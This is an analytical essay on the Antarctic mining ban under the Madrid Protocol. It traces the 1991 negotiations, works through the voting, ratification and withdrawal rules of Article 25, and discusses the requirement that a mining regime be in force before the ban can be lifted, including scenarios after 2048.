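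The United States came to doubt that the parties could lift the ban because of the treaty's review article, then numbered 24 and now Article 25. According to *U.S. targets last wilderness*, a report in the campaigning Australian newspaper Green Left that drew on Greenpeace, the text gave every state a veto over mining. If 25 of the 26 Consultative Parties wanted to lift the ban after fifty years, the last one could keep it in place indefinitely. The United States had accepted a similar veto in the minerals convention, but that veto only allowed a single state to stop an area from opening, whereas the new one would allow it to hold the other 25 to a complete ban.

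When delegates returned to Madrid in June, the United States would not agree to the text. The other 25 Consultative Parties were ready to sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*, and Bohlen said that the Americans "simply needed more time". On 26 June, according to Hansard (1991), the British Foreign Office minister Tristan Garel-Jones told the House of Commons that most parties accepted the rest of the Protocol and that the disagreement concerned the review article. When an opposition member asked whether the Americans now wanted majority voting, Garel-Jones declined to answer for them.

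According to Green Left, the United States wanted a right to withdraw on two years' notice. That would have solved the American problem, but any government that found oil could then have given notice, waited two years and started drilling without persuading any other state. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unlikely to Agree to Antarctic Mining Ban* reported that Greenpeace accused the United States of deliberately threatening the Antarctic Treaty.

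The other governments offered a compromise during the June session, and seven delegations, including the American, Australian and French ones, worked on the problem in private. US officials first said that Washington was unlikely to accept. Hawke and other governments then wrote to Bush, and environmental groups lobbied his administration. On 3 July Bush announced that the United States would sign. In his statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991), he credited the "alternative to our proposal offered in Madrid", which he said protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations".

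That alternative is the conditional exit right in Article 25(5)(b). A state may leave the Protocol only after a review conference adopts a change to the mining ban and three years pass without the change entering into force. The drafters modeled this right on Article XII of the Antarctic Treaty.

Both sides gave something up. The United States cannot leave whenever it likes, because other governments must first vote for a change. A single state, such as Australia or France, can still prevent an amendment from entering into force, but it cannot hold the others to the ban forever, because they can then leave the Protocol. The compromise was a good one because it treats a state that wants to mine alone differently from a large group blocked by one or two holdouts.

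The episode also shows that a reluctant power can gain leverage by waiting. The United States objected when nearly everything else was settled, every other Consultative Party was ready to sign and the anniversary was days away. The Protocol could not take effect without US ratification, so the other parties had to address the objection. Negotiators of an AI halt could expect similar pressure from whichever country leads in AI, and they would do better to draft the exit clause early than in the final week.

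Governments adopted the Protocol on 4 October 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991) reports that Carlos Blasco, the Spanish diplomat who had chaired the talks, told reporters that after fifty years the ban would be "virtually impossible to reverse". Bush had welcomed the same text because it kept options open. Each government could present the amendment clause at home in the way that suited it, which probably helped them agree.

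### Competing explanations

The convention failed because Article 62 let a single refusal stop it and at least one state was willing to refuse. A demanding rule does not stop a treaty by itself. The Protocol had a stricter one, ratification by all 26 Consultative Parties, and still entered into force.

The signatures also suggest that opposition went beyond the two claimants, Australia and France. Of the 20 states whose ratifications counted, 14 signed. The other six were Australia, France and the four countries Hawke had named as supporters (Belgium, India, Italy and West Germany). Even without the special rule for claimants, the convention would have been two states short of the 16 it needed. Some of the four might have signed if Australia had, since there was little point in backing a treaty that could not enter into force. But China and Japan signed after Australia refused, so not every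 government considered signing pointless.

Public opinion is a better explanation of why the opposition grew. Darby (2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Tasmania, argues that non-state actors did most to defeat the convention. The timing fits in Australia, where Hawke's refusal came two months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. It fits less well elsewhere. Argentina signed in March 1989, less than two months after one of its own ships sank in Antarctic waters. Britain signed two days before the Alaskan spill and defended the convention for well over a year afterwards. The spills seem to have mattered most where a government was still undecided and faced an election.

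Money and sovereignty also played a part. Paul Keating, Australia's treasurer, had opposed the convention since 1988, before either accident, and the treasury objected to the lost revenue and the lack of rules against subsidies. *Australia and the Convention for the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (Blay and Tsamenyi 1990) considers both economic and environmental reasons for Australia's decision. Australia claims more of Antarctica than any other state, and under the convention an international committee would have granted the mining rights in its sector. A ban brings in no revenue either, but it does not require a claimant to share control of the minerals. That made a ban easier for Australia to accept than the convention, even for people with little concern for the environment.

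These motives only partly explain Australia's decision, because five other claimants signed on the same terms. Keating, the finance minister, came to support a wilderness park, which put him on the same side as the environmental campaigners, though for different reasons. When one state can block a treaty, its government can refuse without settling on a single reason, and objections that would lead to quite different treaties can all support the refusal.

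Anderson, in *Antarctic Treaty Talks Break Down As Scientists Debate Impact Of Mining*, reported that environmentalists also objected to having any mechanism for permitting mining, however rigorous. OTA's forecast of early prospecting under the convention gave this objection some support.

The convention's defenders replied that it was neutral. It neither promoted nor prohibited mining, as OTA put it, and a company would have had to meet demanding conditions before it could drill. Their stronger argument, which Hawke and colleagues largely granted, was that no ban existed in 1989. The only protection was a voluntary restraint that governments had adopted to give themselves time to write mining rules. Rejecting the convention meant giving up a binding treaty that was ready in exchange for one that might never be agreed.

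This fear was reasonable. Jackson (2019), in *Who saved Antarctica?*, a history of the negotiations by a former Australian official, found that blocking the convention seemed simple but rebuilding consensus around an alternative was far more complicated, and concluded that the outcome depended on circumstances nobody could have predicted or orchestrated. Australia's gamble succeeded, but for more than eight years after its refusal, no treaty in force prohibited mining. The voluntary restraint held, and it helped that nobody knew of a deposit worth mining.

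The defenders' work also shaped the treaty that replaced theirs. The treaty handbook traces the Protocol to the recognition, after the minerals convention, that governments could make their older environmental recommendations binding. *New Trends in the Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, an article on the Protocol, describes as ironic the fact that a mining ban originated in a convention that would have permitted mining. Article 25 also addresses the defenders' main worry, that mining might one day begin without rules. Under its regime-first condition, the ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force.

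## Votes, ratifications and the right to leave

Article 25 sets both what a proposal to lift the mining ban must contain, through the regime-first condition, and how many governments must agree to it. The number required changes on 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force. Until then, any one of the 29 Consultative Parties can block a change. After that date, a proposal can also go to a review conference, where it needs fewer votes, and a successful vote can eventually give every member the right to leave the Protocol.

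### Before 2048: unanimous agreement

Article 25(1) lets governments amend the Protocol "at any time" through the procedure in Article XII(1) of the Antarctic Treaty (reprinted in the British *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967*). All the Consultative Parties must agree to an amendment, which enters into force once every one of them has notified the United States, the treaty's depositary, that it has ratified. In his 1992 *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Antarctic Treaty Protocol on Environmental Protection*, President Bush described a ban that nothing "less than unanimous agreement" could change for at least fifty years.

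A government that proposed in 2030 to open one stretch of coast to mining would need the agreement of 28 others, including both Russia and Ukraine. Bulgaria, Czechia and Ukraine gained consultative status after 1991, but their votes count equally under this procedure. All 29 states would then have to ratify the change, with no deadline. Article 25(1) of the Protocol applies only the first paragraph of the Antarctic Treaty's Article XII, and not the second, which lets states leave the Treaty if an amendment from a review conference stalls. If all 29 governments agreed to the proposal in 2030 and one parliament then delayed ratification for ten years, no state would gain a right to leave the Protocol.

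The 13 Protocol parties without consultative status have no vote at this stage. Under Article XII(1)(b), they would have two years from the amendment's entry into force to ratify it, and any that missed the deadline would count as having withdrawn. The article refers to withdrawal from the Antarctic Treaty, but when applied to the Protocol it presumably means withdrawal from the Protocol alone.

The Protocol's technical annexes are easier to change than its main text. An amendment to the annex on environmental impact assessment, for example, normally takes effect a year after the meeting that adopts it, unless a Consultative Party objects or asks for more time. The drafters put the mining ban in the main text, where a party's failure to object to an amendment does not count as approval.

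### The vote at a review conference

The unanimity procedure will remain available after 14 January 2048, but from then on any single Consultative Party can also ask the United States, as depositary, for a review conference, and the others cannot refuse. Article 25(2) requires the conference to meet "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline. The Article also doesn't limit repeated requests, so a government whose proposal failed could ask for another conference the next year.

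Under Article 25(3), the conference adopts an amendment by "a majority of the Parties", including three-quarters of the original 26. The Protocol's preamble defines "the Parties" as all states that belong to the Protocol, with or without consultative status. *Parties*, the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat's membership list, shows 42, so a majority is 22. Three-quarters of 26 is 19.5, so the majority must include at least 20 of the original states.

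A proposal could therefore pass with the votes of 20 of the original 26 and any two other parties. Any seven of the original 26 can block it, even if the other 35 parties all vote for it. The seven claimant states all belong to the original 26, so they could keep the ban in place alone by voting together.

A state that stays away probably counts against the proposal. The Antarctic Treaty's review clause requires a majority of the parties "there represented", and the minerals convention usually counted only members present and voting. Article 25(3) has no such phrase. All 29 Consultative Parties attended the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, but only 15 of the other 29 Treaty parties did, according to the meeting's *Host Country Communiqué*. If 22 or more of the original 26 supported an amendment, its sponsors would not need anyone else. With fewer, they might have to persuade some of the absentees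 just to send a delegation.

That could change as membership grows. Any member of the United Nations can join the Antarctic Treaty, and any Treaty party can join the Protocol, without needing the Consultative Parties' approval. If all 58 Treaty parties belonged to the Protocol, a majority would be 30, and the original 26 could not adopt an amendment by themselves. Opponents of mining could raise the number of votes needed by encouraging sympathetic states to join. Supporters could recruit allies too, but those allies would not count toward the 20 votes needed from the original 26.

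### Ratification by the original 26

Under Article 25(4), an adopted amendment binds nobody until three-quarters of the Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all of the original 26. Three-quarters of the 29 Consultative Parties is 22, so the 26 compulsory ratifications already exceed that threshold. Any one of the original 26 can block the amendment by refusing to ratify it.

The three-quarters rule has no effect until there are 35 Consultative Parties. Three-quarters of 34 is 25.5, which 26 ratifications satisfy. Three-quarters of 35 is 26.25, so a 27th state, one of the nine that joined after 1991, would also have to ratify.

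The number of Consultative Parties is unlikely to reach 35 soon, because any existing one can keep an applicant out. Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021, according to Ferrada (2026) in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*. Both are still waiting, as are Türkiye and Colombia. Even if all four got in, the total would be 33. Only three states have gained consultative status since governments adopted the Protocol: Bulgaria in 1998, Ukraine in 2004 and Czechia in 2014.

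Those three states can veto an amendment under the unanimity procedure but not under the conference procedure. After 2048, an amendment could enter into force without Ukraine's vote or ratification. Article 25(4) does not settle whether the new mining rules would then apply to Ukraine. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so Ukraine would probably remain under the old ban while other members licensed mines.

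Article 25 ties the special votes on ending the mining ban to the consultative status that 26 countries held when governments adopted the Protocol in 1991. Fourteen of those countries joined the Antarctic Treaty after its signing and could lose that status if they gave up research in Antarctica. As the article is written, a country that lost its seat at the annual meeting this way could still block the end of the ban. The Soviet Union, one of the 26, broke up less than three months after the adoption, and Russia took its place.

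With the membership of 2026, the thresholds are as follows.

| Step | Who counts | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment at any time: agreement | 29 Consultative Parties | 29 | 1 |
| Amendment at any time: ratification | 29 Consultative Parties | 29 | 1 |
| Request for a review conference, from 14 January 2048 | 29 Consultative Parties | 1 | Nobody can block it |
| Adoption at the conference | 42 Protocol parties | 22, including 20 of the original 26 | 7 of the original 26, or any 21 parties |
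| Ratification after the conference | 29 Consultative Parties | All of the original 26 | 1 of the original 26 |

### Mistakes in published summaries

Several well-placed organisations have misstated these rules. The Australian Antarctic Program says adoption requires a majority of "all Consultative Parties", including three-quarters of the original 26. A majority of the 29 Consultative Parties is 15, so 20 of the original 26 could adopt an amendment on their own if this were correct, but under Article 25(3) they would be two votes short.

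The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC) makes a different mistake in *The Antarctic Treaty – What Happens in 2048?* (2024), giving the threshold as three-quarters of the Consultative Parties. That is 22 states, which happens to be the correct total, but it counts the wrong ones. Nineteen of the original 26 plus Bulgaria, Czechia and Ukraine would make 22, but their amendment would fail because newer members do not count toward the votes required from the original 26. ASOC also writes that any party can call for a review conference, but only Consultative Parties have that right.

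*The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, from the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, states the adoption rule correctly but adds that introducing a mining regime "would require consensus". *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes a regime agreed by consensus. Article 25 does not require consensus. A regime that forms part of an amendment passes or fails by the votes in the table. A consensus rule would make little difference in the end, since all of the original 26 must ratify, but it would matter at the conference, where an amendment can pass even if six of them oppose it.

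These errors matter because once a conference has adopted an amendment to the mining ban, a failure to ratify it can give countries the right to leave the Protocol. The Australian, ASOC and Secretariat summaries all omit this. Governments do pay attention to the official wording. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023) has an appendix on changes to what the Secretariat's website says about the mining ban.

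### The conditional exit right

If a review conference adopts a change to the mining ban and the change is still not in force three years later, Article 25(5)(b) allows any party to withdraw from the Protocol by notifying the United States. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the notice arrives.

The right to leave covers "any such modification or amendment", and the sentence just before it concerns changes to Article 7 proposed at a review conference. On the natural reading, then, neither a stalled amendment to another article nor an amendment to the ban that governments had agreed unanimously under Article 25(1) would let anyone leave.

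All 42 parties have the right to leave, including those that voted against the amendment and those that voted for it but never ratified it. The drafters could have limited this right to states that had ratified the amendment. Because they did not, a government could support a mining regime at the conference, withhold ratification for three years and then leave, escaping both the ban and the rules it had voted for. It would first need at least 19 others of the original 26 to adopt the amendment, but it would not have to tell them its plan.

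Article 25(5)(b) also sets no end date for the right to withdraw. Once the three years have passed, a party may give notice "at any time thereafter". If the last ratification arrived in the fourth year and the amendment entered into force, nothing in the text would cancel the right to withdraw. One late amendment could therefore permanently turn the Protocol into a treaty that any party can leave on two years' notice, which is roughly what the United States asked for in June 1991 and the other governments declined.

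No state could use the withdrawal clause to leave the Protocol before 2053. Daily Maverick (2025) refers to a "withdrawal clause from January 2048", but that is the earliest date anyone can request the conference, and at least five years must pass after the conference adopts an amendment before a state can be out. The first departure would probably come later than 2053, because the conference would have to agree on mining rules as well as on ending the ban. Negotiating the minerals convention took six years. If governments waited until 2048 to start and needed as long again, the first departures could not take effect until about 2059.

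The Protocol has no other withdrawal clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty only in the ways that the treaty or the Convention allows, such as with the consent of all the other parties. The history also counts against an implied right to leave the Protocol, because many of the same governments had written a general withdrawal clause into the minerals convention three years earlier. As with any treaty, a government could still announce that it was leaving and ignore the rules, but it would be breaking the Protocol, and the other members could treat its departure as a breach.

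Disagreements about the exit right could be hard to settle. The Protocol's compulsory dispute procedure covers the mining ban, environmental assessment, emergency response and the annexes, but not Article 25, which contains the exit right. Suppose Argentina argued that an amendment had failed because abstentions count as votes against it, while the United States argued that the amendment had passed and prepared to leave. Argentina could demand consultations about Article 25 but could not force the United States into arbitration. It might instead bring a case under Article 7, the mining ban, claiming that the ban still bound the United States. The tribunal would then have to decide whether it could interpret Article 25 to resolve that claim.

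### What still binds a state that leaves

A state that leaves the Protocol remains a party to the Antarctic Treaty, which the Protocol supplements without changing. It would still have to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, give advance notice of its expeditions, and not dump radioactive waste there. Inspectors from the Consultative Parties could still enter its installations, including any mine, at any time.

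The Treaty has no rule against mining. For a mining company, the most important remaining rule would be Article IV, which stops activity in Antarctica from creating or supporting a territorial claim. The departing government could issue its company a licence, but that government could not become the owner of the deposit, and other governments would not have to recognise the licence.

The departing state would leave the whole Protocol, including its annexes, as well as the mining ban. The Protocol would no longer require it to assess environmental impacts before starting work or to follow rules on waste, wildlife and pollution from ships. The state would also no longer be bound by the Protocol's compulsory dispute procedure. Under the Antarctic Treaty, a case can go to the International Court of Justice only if every state involved consents.

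A Consultative Party that left the Protocol would apparently keep its seat at the annual meeting. Article 22(4) bars the Consultative Parties from admitting a state that has not joined the Protocol, but it has no rule for removing a member that later leaves. The state could run a mine and still block decisions that require consensus, including any new measure against its mine.

The states that stayed would have few ways to respond. Article 13 requires them to make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, to ensure that nobody acts against the Protocol. Their meeting must also draw a non-member's attention to any activity that affects the Protocol's objectives. Neither duty comes with sanctions. The departing government might face a bigger obstacle at home, where it would have to repeal any law against Antarctic mining, such as the one the US Congress passed in 1990.

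A government that wanted a faster route might consider leaving the Antarctic Treaty instead, a possibility Daily Maverick raised in discussing the United States. Since 1991, any Consultative Party has been able to request a conference to review the Treaty, but none has. Such a conference can approve an amendment on any subject by a majority of the parties attending, including a majority of the Consultative Parties. If the amendment then did not take effect, a state could leave the Treaty about four years after the vote. This route requires support from only 15 Consultative Parties, and the original 26 have no special role.

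But leaving the Treaty might not end the state's obligations under the Protocol. Only Treaty parties can join the Protocol, which suggests that membership of one depends on the other. Yet no clause ends a state's Protocol membership when it leaves the Treaty. The departing state would also lose its seat at the annual meeting and Article IV's protection for its territorial position. Reopening the dispute over who owns Antarctica would make it harder for a government to secure mining rights.

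### Nineteen in favour

Suppose that in 2048 a conference votes on an amendment to allow mining, and 35 of the 42 Protocol parties support it, including 19 of the original 26. The amendment fails because it needed 20 of the original 26. The three-year period begins only when an amendment is adopted, so no party gains the right to leave. The seven opponents can hold the other 35 to the ban as long as all seven keep voting against the amendment.

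The supporters' best course would be to request another conference and win over one of the seven opponents, which would give them a twentieth vote. The other six could still keep the ban in force by refusing to ratify, but after three years any party could give notice of withdrawal. Winning the twentieth vote might therefore be enough for a government that wants to mine and does not much care about the agreed rules.

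### Twenty-five in favour and one refusal

Suppose that 25 of the original 26 members vote for the amendment and ratify it promptly, but France refuses. The 25 votes are enough to adopt the amendment without the newer members. France's refusal keeps it from entering into force, so mining remains illegal for every member of the Protocol. Three years after the vote, any member can give notice of withdrawal, and the ban stops applying to that member two years later.

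France can therefore keep the others bound by the ban for five years, but after that only for as long as they choose to stay. Their departure would not bring the amendment into force, because Article 25(4) still requires ratification by all of the original 26 and makes no exception for members that have left. The states that left would have no common mining rules unless they made a separate agreement.

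### Everyone in favour, but slow to ratify

The right to leave can also arise when nobody opposes the amendment. The table shows how long 26 ratifications could take for an amendment adopted by a conference on 4 October 2048, if countries ratified it at the same pace as the Protocol itself. The Protocol's dates are from Verdragenbank.

| Time since adoption | Original 26 that had ratified the Protocol | Same point for the amendment | Effect |
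|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 | October 2051 | Any party can give notice |
| 5 years | 22 | October 2053 | The first departures take effect |
| 6 years and 2 months | 26 | December 2054 | The amendment enters into force |

An amendment takes effect as soon as the last required state ratifies it, without the thirty-day wait that applied to the Protocol. But a state that gave notice of withdrawal at the first opportunity would still leave the Protocol 14 months before the new mining rules applied to anyone.

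The four slowest states to ratify in the 1990s were Finland, the United States, Russia and Japan, and domestic law accounts for at least some of the delay. The US Senate approved ratification in October 1992, but Congress still had to pass legislation to carry out the Protocol, according to *US Senate endorses environmental protocol*, a note published at the time in the *Antarctic Journal of the United States*. The United States did not ratify until April 1997. Japan enacted its law in May 1997, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, and ratified that December.

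Governments might move faster with a three-year deadline, which they did not have in the 1990s. But an amendment allowing mining would probably need more national legislation than the Protocol did, including rules for licences, inspections and liability. Three years looks too short for 26 legislatures, and a government that wanted to leave could ensure the deadline was missed by delaying its own ratification.

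### Whether the exit right weakens the veto

Because of the exit right, a state can arguably no longer keep the ban simply by vetoing the amendment. It has to choose between regulated mining under the amendment and the departure of states that might mine without any rules.

This describes France's position in the example well, particularly if France refuses for environmental reasons. Ratifying would mean mining under agreed safeguards, while refusing could release other states from both the ban and the Protocol's rules on waste and wildlife. France might still win concessions by refusing, but the other 25 states would not have to accept whatever it asked.

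The strength of the pressure depends on whether the other states would really leave. Oxman's doubts about threats to leave the minerals convention apply here too. A company needs exclusive rights that other governments recognise, and leaving the Protocol does not provide them. A state that left alone would have a weak claim to any deposit and would face criticism from 41 other states, so France could reasonably refuse to give in to its threat.

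Twenty-five states leaving together would be in a much better position. They would already have a complete mining regime, because the amendment had to contain one. They could sign the same text as a new treaty and recognise one another's licences, so their departure need not lead to unregulated mining. France would lose its veto over the rules and any part in running them. The plan would work less well in the sector that France claims, because France would not have accepted the new treaty or its licences.

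The choice also arises only after a conference has adopted an amendment. If seven of the original 26 vote against it, the ban stays in place and no country gains the right to leave. A government that wants to preserve the ban should therefore not rely on refusing to ratify. It needs six allies among the original 26 before the conference votes, and it has to keep them at every later conference.

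## The requirement that a mining regime be in force first

A review conference could not simply repeal the ban, even if every state there favoured mining. In the Centre for International Law's text of the Protocol, Article 25(5)(a) keeps the ban in place "unless there is in force a binding legal regime" on mining. The regime must include an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and, if so, on what conditions. It must also "fully safeguard the interests" of all the states referred to in Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which deals with territorial claims. Any amendment to Article 7 proposed at a review conference must therefore include such a regime.

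The negotiators left little guidance on how to read Article 25(5)(a). In the Final Act of the 1991 meeting, they recorded agreed understandings on matters such as ice harvesting and the powers of arbitrators, but none on this provision. The best guide is the 1988 minerals convention, because much of the provision's wording resembles the convention's.

### What the words require

The words "shall continue" make the ban the default. Governments do not have to renew it, and they have no deadline for writing mining rules or even for discussing them. The Protocol gives a government that wants mining no grounds to complain if talks stall, unlike the 1977 restraint, which depended on progress towards agreed rules.

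The regime must be both "binding" and "in force", which rules out guidelines, voluntary codes, and any text that governments have adopted but not ratified. The Protocol does not specify what form the regime must take. An annex on mining would probably meet the requirement, just as a separate treaty would, because the Final Act uses the same expression, "binding legal regime", for liability rules that governments were to write as an annex to the Protocol.

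The regime must provide a means of determining "whether" mining is acceptable, so it must allow for refusal. An amendment that opened the whole Ross Sea to any insured company would probably not meet this requirement, because it would permit mining there without any such determination. A regime could also be in force for decades without anyone getting a permit.

The minerals convention, reprinted in *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, described its purpose in nearly the same terms. Article 2 called it a means for "determining whether Antarctic mineral resource activities are acceptable" and for governing those that were. The convention counted prospecting among these activities and defined mineral resources as non-living, non-renewable natural resources, including fossil fuels and metals. Article 25(5)(a) of the Protocol also refers to "Antarctic mineral resource activities"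 but does not define them. Patrick Flamm and Alan Hemmings, in a 2022 paper on Antarctic oil and gas for the German research institute GIGA, assume that the convention's definitions are still legally relevant. If they are right, the regime would have to cover the search for minerals as well as their extraction.

The reference to Article IV covers the seven claimants, states with a basis of claim, and states that recognise no claims. The minerals convention's preamble also called for a regime acceptable to all of them, and the convention guaranteed committee seats in an attempt to provide one.

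Article 25(5)(a) may require more than that, because the Protocol protects "interests", whereas Article IV preserves legal positions. A claimant could argue that its interests include a share of the royalties from its sector. No tribunal can rule on Article IV matters, so the claimant would have to argue this in the negotiations. As one of the original 26, it could support its argument by refusing to ratify.

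### Whether the condition binds a unanimous decision

Before 2048, all the Consultative Parties must agree to any change to the ban. It is less clear whether they would also need a mining regime in force. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* applies this requirement whether governments remove the ban by unanimous agreement or by a vote at a review conference. William Muntean, writing for CSIS, also describes the requirement without limiting it to review conferences.

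The wording of Article 25(5)(a) gives this view good support. The first sentence applies "with respect to Article 7" and mentions no particular procedure. The review conference appears only in the last sentence, which covers what an amendment must include.

A serious counterargument is that governments could use a single unanimous amendment to delete both the ban and the regime-first condition, putting nothing in their place. Article 25(1) allows them to amend "this Protocol" at any time, and the condition is part of the Protocol. The drafters qualified Article 25(1) only to preserve the separate rules for annexes, though they could also have made it subject to the condition. Under the general law of treaties, parties can also change what they have agreed, including a clause meant to make change difficult.

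This argument is strongest when every party to a treaty agrees, but Article 25(1) requires only the Consultative Parties to agree. Canada, for example, is not a Consultative Party. It joined a treaty that bars mining until rules for it are in force, and it would have no vote on removing that requirement.

As long as the condition stands, it probably applies even to a unanimous amendment, but the governments can probably delete it if they all agree. The Australian summary is right about the first point but too absolute if it is meant to deny the second. The disagreement has little practical effect, because any one of the 29 governments can refuse to repeal the ban until it has seen the rules.

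A similar gap exists after 2048. Only an amendment to Article 7 has to include a regime, so a conference could first amend Article 25 to remove the condition, and a later conference could then repeal the ban. All of the original 26 would have to ratify both amendments, and any one of them could block either. The condition is therefore only as secure as that veto, which also protects the ban itself.

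### How a regime can be in force before the amendment that contains it

Suppose a conference in 2050 adopts an amendment that repeals Article 7 and sets up a permit system. Read literally, the rules keep the ban in place until the permit system is in force, but the permit system cannot be in force until the amendment that repeals the ban is.

One way out is for governments to negotiate and ratify a separate mining treaty, and only then amend Article 7. CSIS describes the requirement this way, with the regime entering into force "before removing or amending Article 7", and the Australian summary suggests the same order. Ratifying twice would be slow, but it would let governments set up a commission, appoint inspectors, agree on liability rules, and find out whether these worked together before any company was allowed to drill.

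Alternatively, the regime and the repeal could take effect together. On the day the last of the original 26 ratified, the permit system would be in force, the condition would be met and the ban would end. This reading fits the text better, because the last sentence of Article 25(5)(a) begins with "Therefore", which presents the combined amendment as the way to satisfy the condition. There would also be little reason to "include" in an amendment a regime that was already in force. Flamm and Hemmings seem to read it the same way. They write that lifting the ban requires a regime like the minerals convention "but that is in force", and then treat the regime and the amendment as one package with a single three-year deadline. Governments that preferred to bring the regime into force first and then lift the ban could still do so.

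Taking both steps on the same day creates a different problem, because a regime can be in force before it is ready to operate. Its commission might have no staff or inspectors, and its members might not have agreed who pays for an oil spill. The minerals convention required liability to be settled before anyone could apply to explore. Article 25(5)(a) has no such requirement, so a future regime would need its own.

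### How much the regime must contain

According to ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol*, mining could not occur until a "comprehensive" binding regime existed, even if governments had agreed to lift the ban. Article 25(5)(a) does not use the word "comprehensive" or mention environmental standards, liability or inspection.

A one-page amendment could let the Consultative Parties approve any mine by majority vote, on whatever conditions they choose. It would be binding and contain an agreed means of decision. Argentina could object that the amendment would not "fully" safeguard its interests, because a majority might impose a mine on the territory it claims. The drafters could meet that objection, still within one page, by requiring the consent of any claimant affected.

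The best argument against such a thin text is that a "regime" means more than a voting rule. The minerals convention, which used similar wording, had more than sixty articles, and Flamm and Hemmings expect a replacement to resemble it. That is a reasonable forecast of what 26 governments would insist on before ratifying, but it is harder to defend as a legal minimum, because the drafters had the convention's detailed tests available and did not make them part of the condition.

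The rest of the Protocol would fill some of the gap if the amendment left it unchanged. Article 3 lists much the same points about information, technology, monitoring and accidents as the minerals convention did. But the convention prohibited mining until the responsible body judged that its tests were met, whereas Article 3 only requires governments to take these points into account.

Annex I also requires a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation for any project likely to have more than a minor or transitory impact. The evaluation must examine alternatives, including not going ahead. Other governments have 90 days to comment on the draft, and the annual meeting must have a chance to consider it, though waiting for the meeting cannot delay the decision by more than 15 months. The meeting cannot use this procedure to veto the project. Other states would therefore get information and some delay,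 but any real control over a mine would have to come from the new regime.

No independent body would check whether the regime was good enough, because the Protocol's compulsory dispute procedure does not cover Article 25. This matters mainly for the conditional exit right, since states that wanted to leave could adopt a minimal regime just to start the three-year period. It matters little for bringing an amendment into force, because each of the original 26 states can judge the text for itself and refuse to ratify.

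Their opponents would have a good answer if the amendment contained no regime. The exit right applies when "any such" amendment is not in force in time, and an amendment to Article 7 without a regime is not the kind that Article 25(5)(a) allows. Opponents would find it harder to make this argument against a minimal regime, because the Protocol sets no clear minimum for what a regime must contain. A short list of required contents, such as liability rules and a working inspectorate, would have given them a standard to cite.

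The exit right also explains a dispute over how to describe the condition. Daily Maverick's *Revelations on Russia's Antarctic oil and gas hunt spark global attention* (2024) calls it a "dangerous half-truth" to claim that lifting the ban after 2048 will always require consensus and a regulatory pact. The criticism is too strong when applied to members of the Protocol, because Article 25(5)(a) does require a regime before they can mine. But it is a fair warning about the exit right, which does not depend on a regime ever taking effect.

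### Reviving the 1988 convention

The minerals convention is a complete mining regime that already exists on paper, and nobody formally cancelled it. The period for signing it closed in November 1989, but parties to the Antarctic Treaty can still join by accession, and the convention has no deadline for entering into force. It would fit the wording of Article 25(5)(a) better than a one-page amendment would.

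A government that wanted mining could argue that bringing the convention into force would end the ban without a vote under Article 25. It could read "unless there is in force" to mean that the ban lapses as soon as a suitable regime exists. Article 4(2) of the Protocol seems to support this reading, because it preserves members' rights under other instruments "in force within the Antarctic Treaty system", and the minerals convention describes itself as an integral part of that system. On this argument, the 16 ratifications the convention needs could open Antarctica to mining.

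The argument is clever but probably wrong. A rule that the ban continues unless a regime exists does not mean that the ban ends once one does. If it did, 16 states could remove a ban whose removal requires ratification by 26 under Article 25(4). Article 2 of the minerals convention also requires members to keep any mining consistent with their obligations under the rest of the treaty system, which now include the ban. Since the convention and the Protocol each defer to the other, those provisions do not settle much, and the specific amendment rules in Article 25 should prevail. A revived convention could supply the regime, but governments would still have to amend Article 7.

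Reviving the convention would also be awkward in practice. East Germany, one of the 20 states whose ratifications counted, no longer exists. Australia and France would have to accept the treaty they rejected in 1989. The convention guarantees Commission seats only to parties that held consultative status in November 1988, which leaves out Ecuador, Finland, the Netherlands, Peru and South Korea, five of the original 26. These five would have to qualify for seats through research or by sponsoring mining, and each could refuse to ratify the amendment to Article 7 until it was offered better terms.

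Negotiators are more likely to copy the convention's articles into a new text and correct the membership rules. This could save some of the six years the original talks took, though governments would still have to settle the points the convention left open, such as liability.

### Who gains from delay

Requiring a mining regime to be in force first leaves the work to governments that want mining. They have to draft the rules, win over the claimants and get the result through 26 national ratification processes before a company can earn anything. Governments that oppose mining do not have to propose an alternative. They can raise real difficulties about royalties or oil spills, and the ban stays in place while any of them remains unsolved.

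Opponents also benefit because mining has never started. As Flamm and Hemmings point out, giving up something that has not begun is easier and cheaper than starting it and trying to stop later. No town depends on an Antarctic oilfield, and no government collects tax from one. A government that blocks the rules disappoints companies that plan to mine, but it does not close a business or put anyone out of work. Once a mine opened, its owners and workers would have an interest in keeping it open.

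The drawback of this requirement is that the rules may not exist when governments need them. The Protocol partly addresses OTA's concern about an unregulated "gold rush", since a company that makes a discovery is no longer free to drill. But it also gives opponents of mining a reason not to write rules even as a precaution, because a finished regime would remove one of the main obstacles to lifting the ban. If demand for Antarctic oil rose quickly, governments might have to write the rules in a hurry, with some of them already threatening to leave.

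Flamm and Hemmings think the default is too weak. They argue that the possibility of a review leaves a "twinkling green light" for mining and that this already affects how governments behave. They want the Consultative Parties to commit now never to extract Antarctic oil or gas, preferably in a legally binding Measure adopted at an annual meeting. Other minerals would stay under the existing ban. The Measure would rest on the Antarctic Treaty, so it would apparently still bind a state that left the Protocol. Some governments are likely to resist it for that reason.

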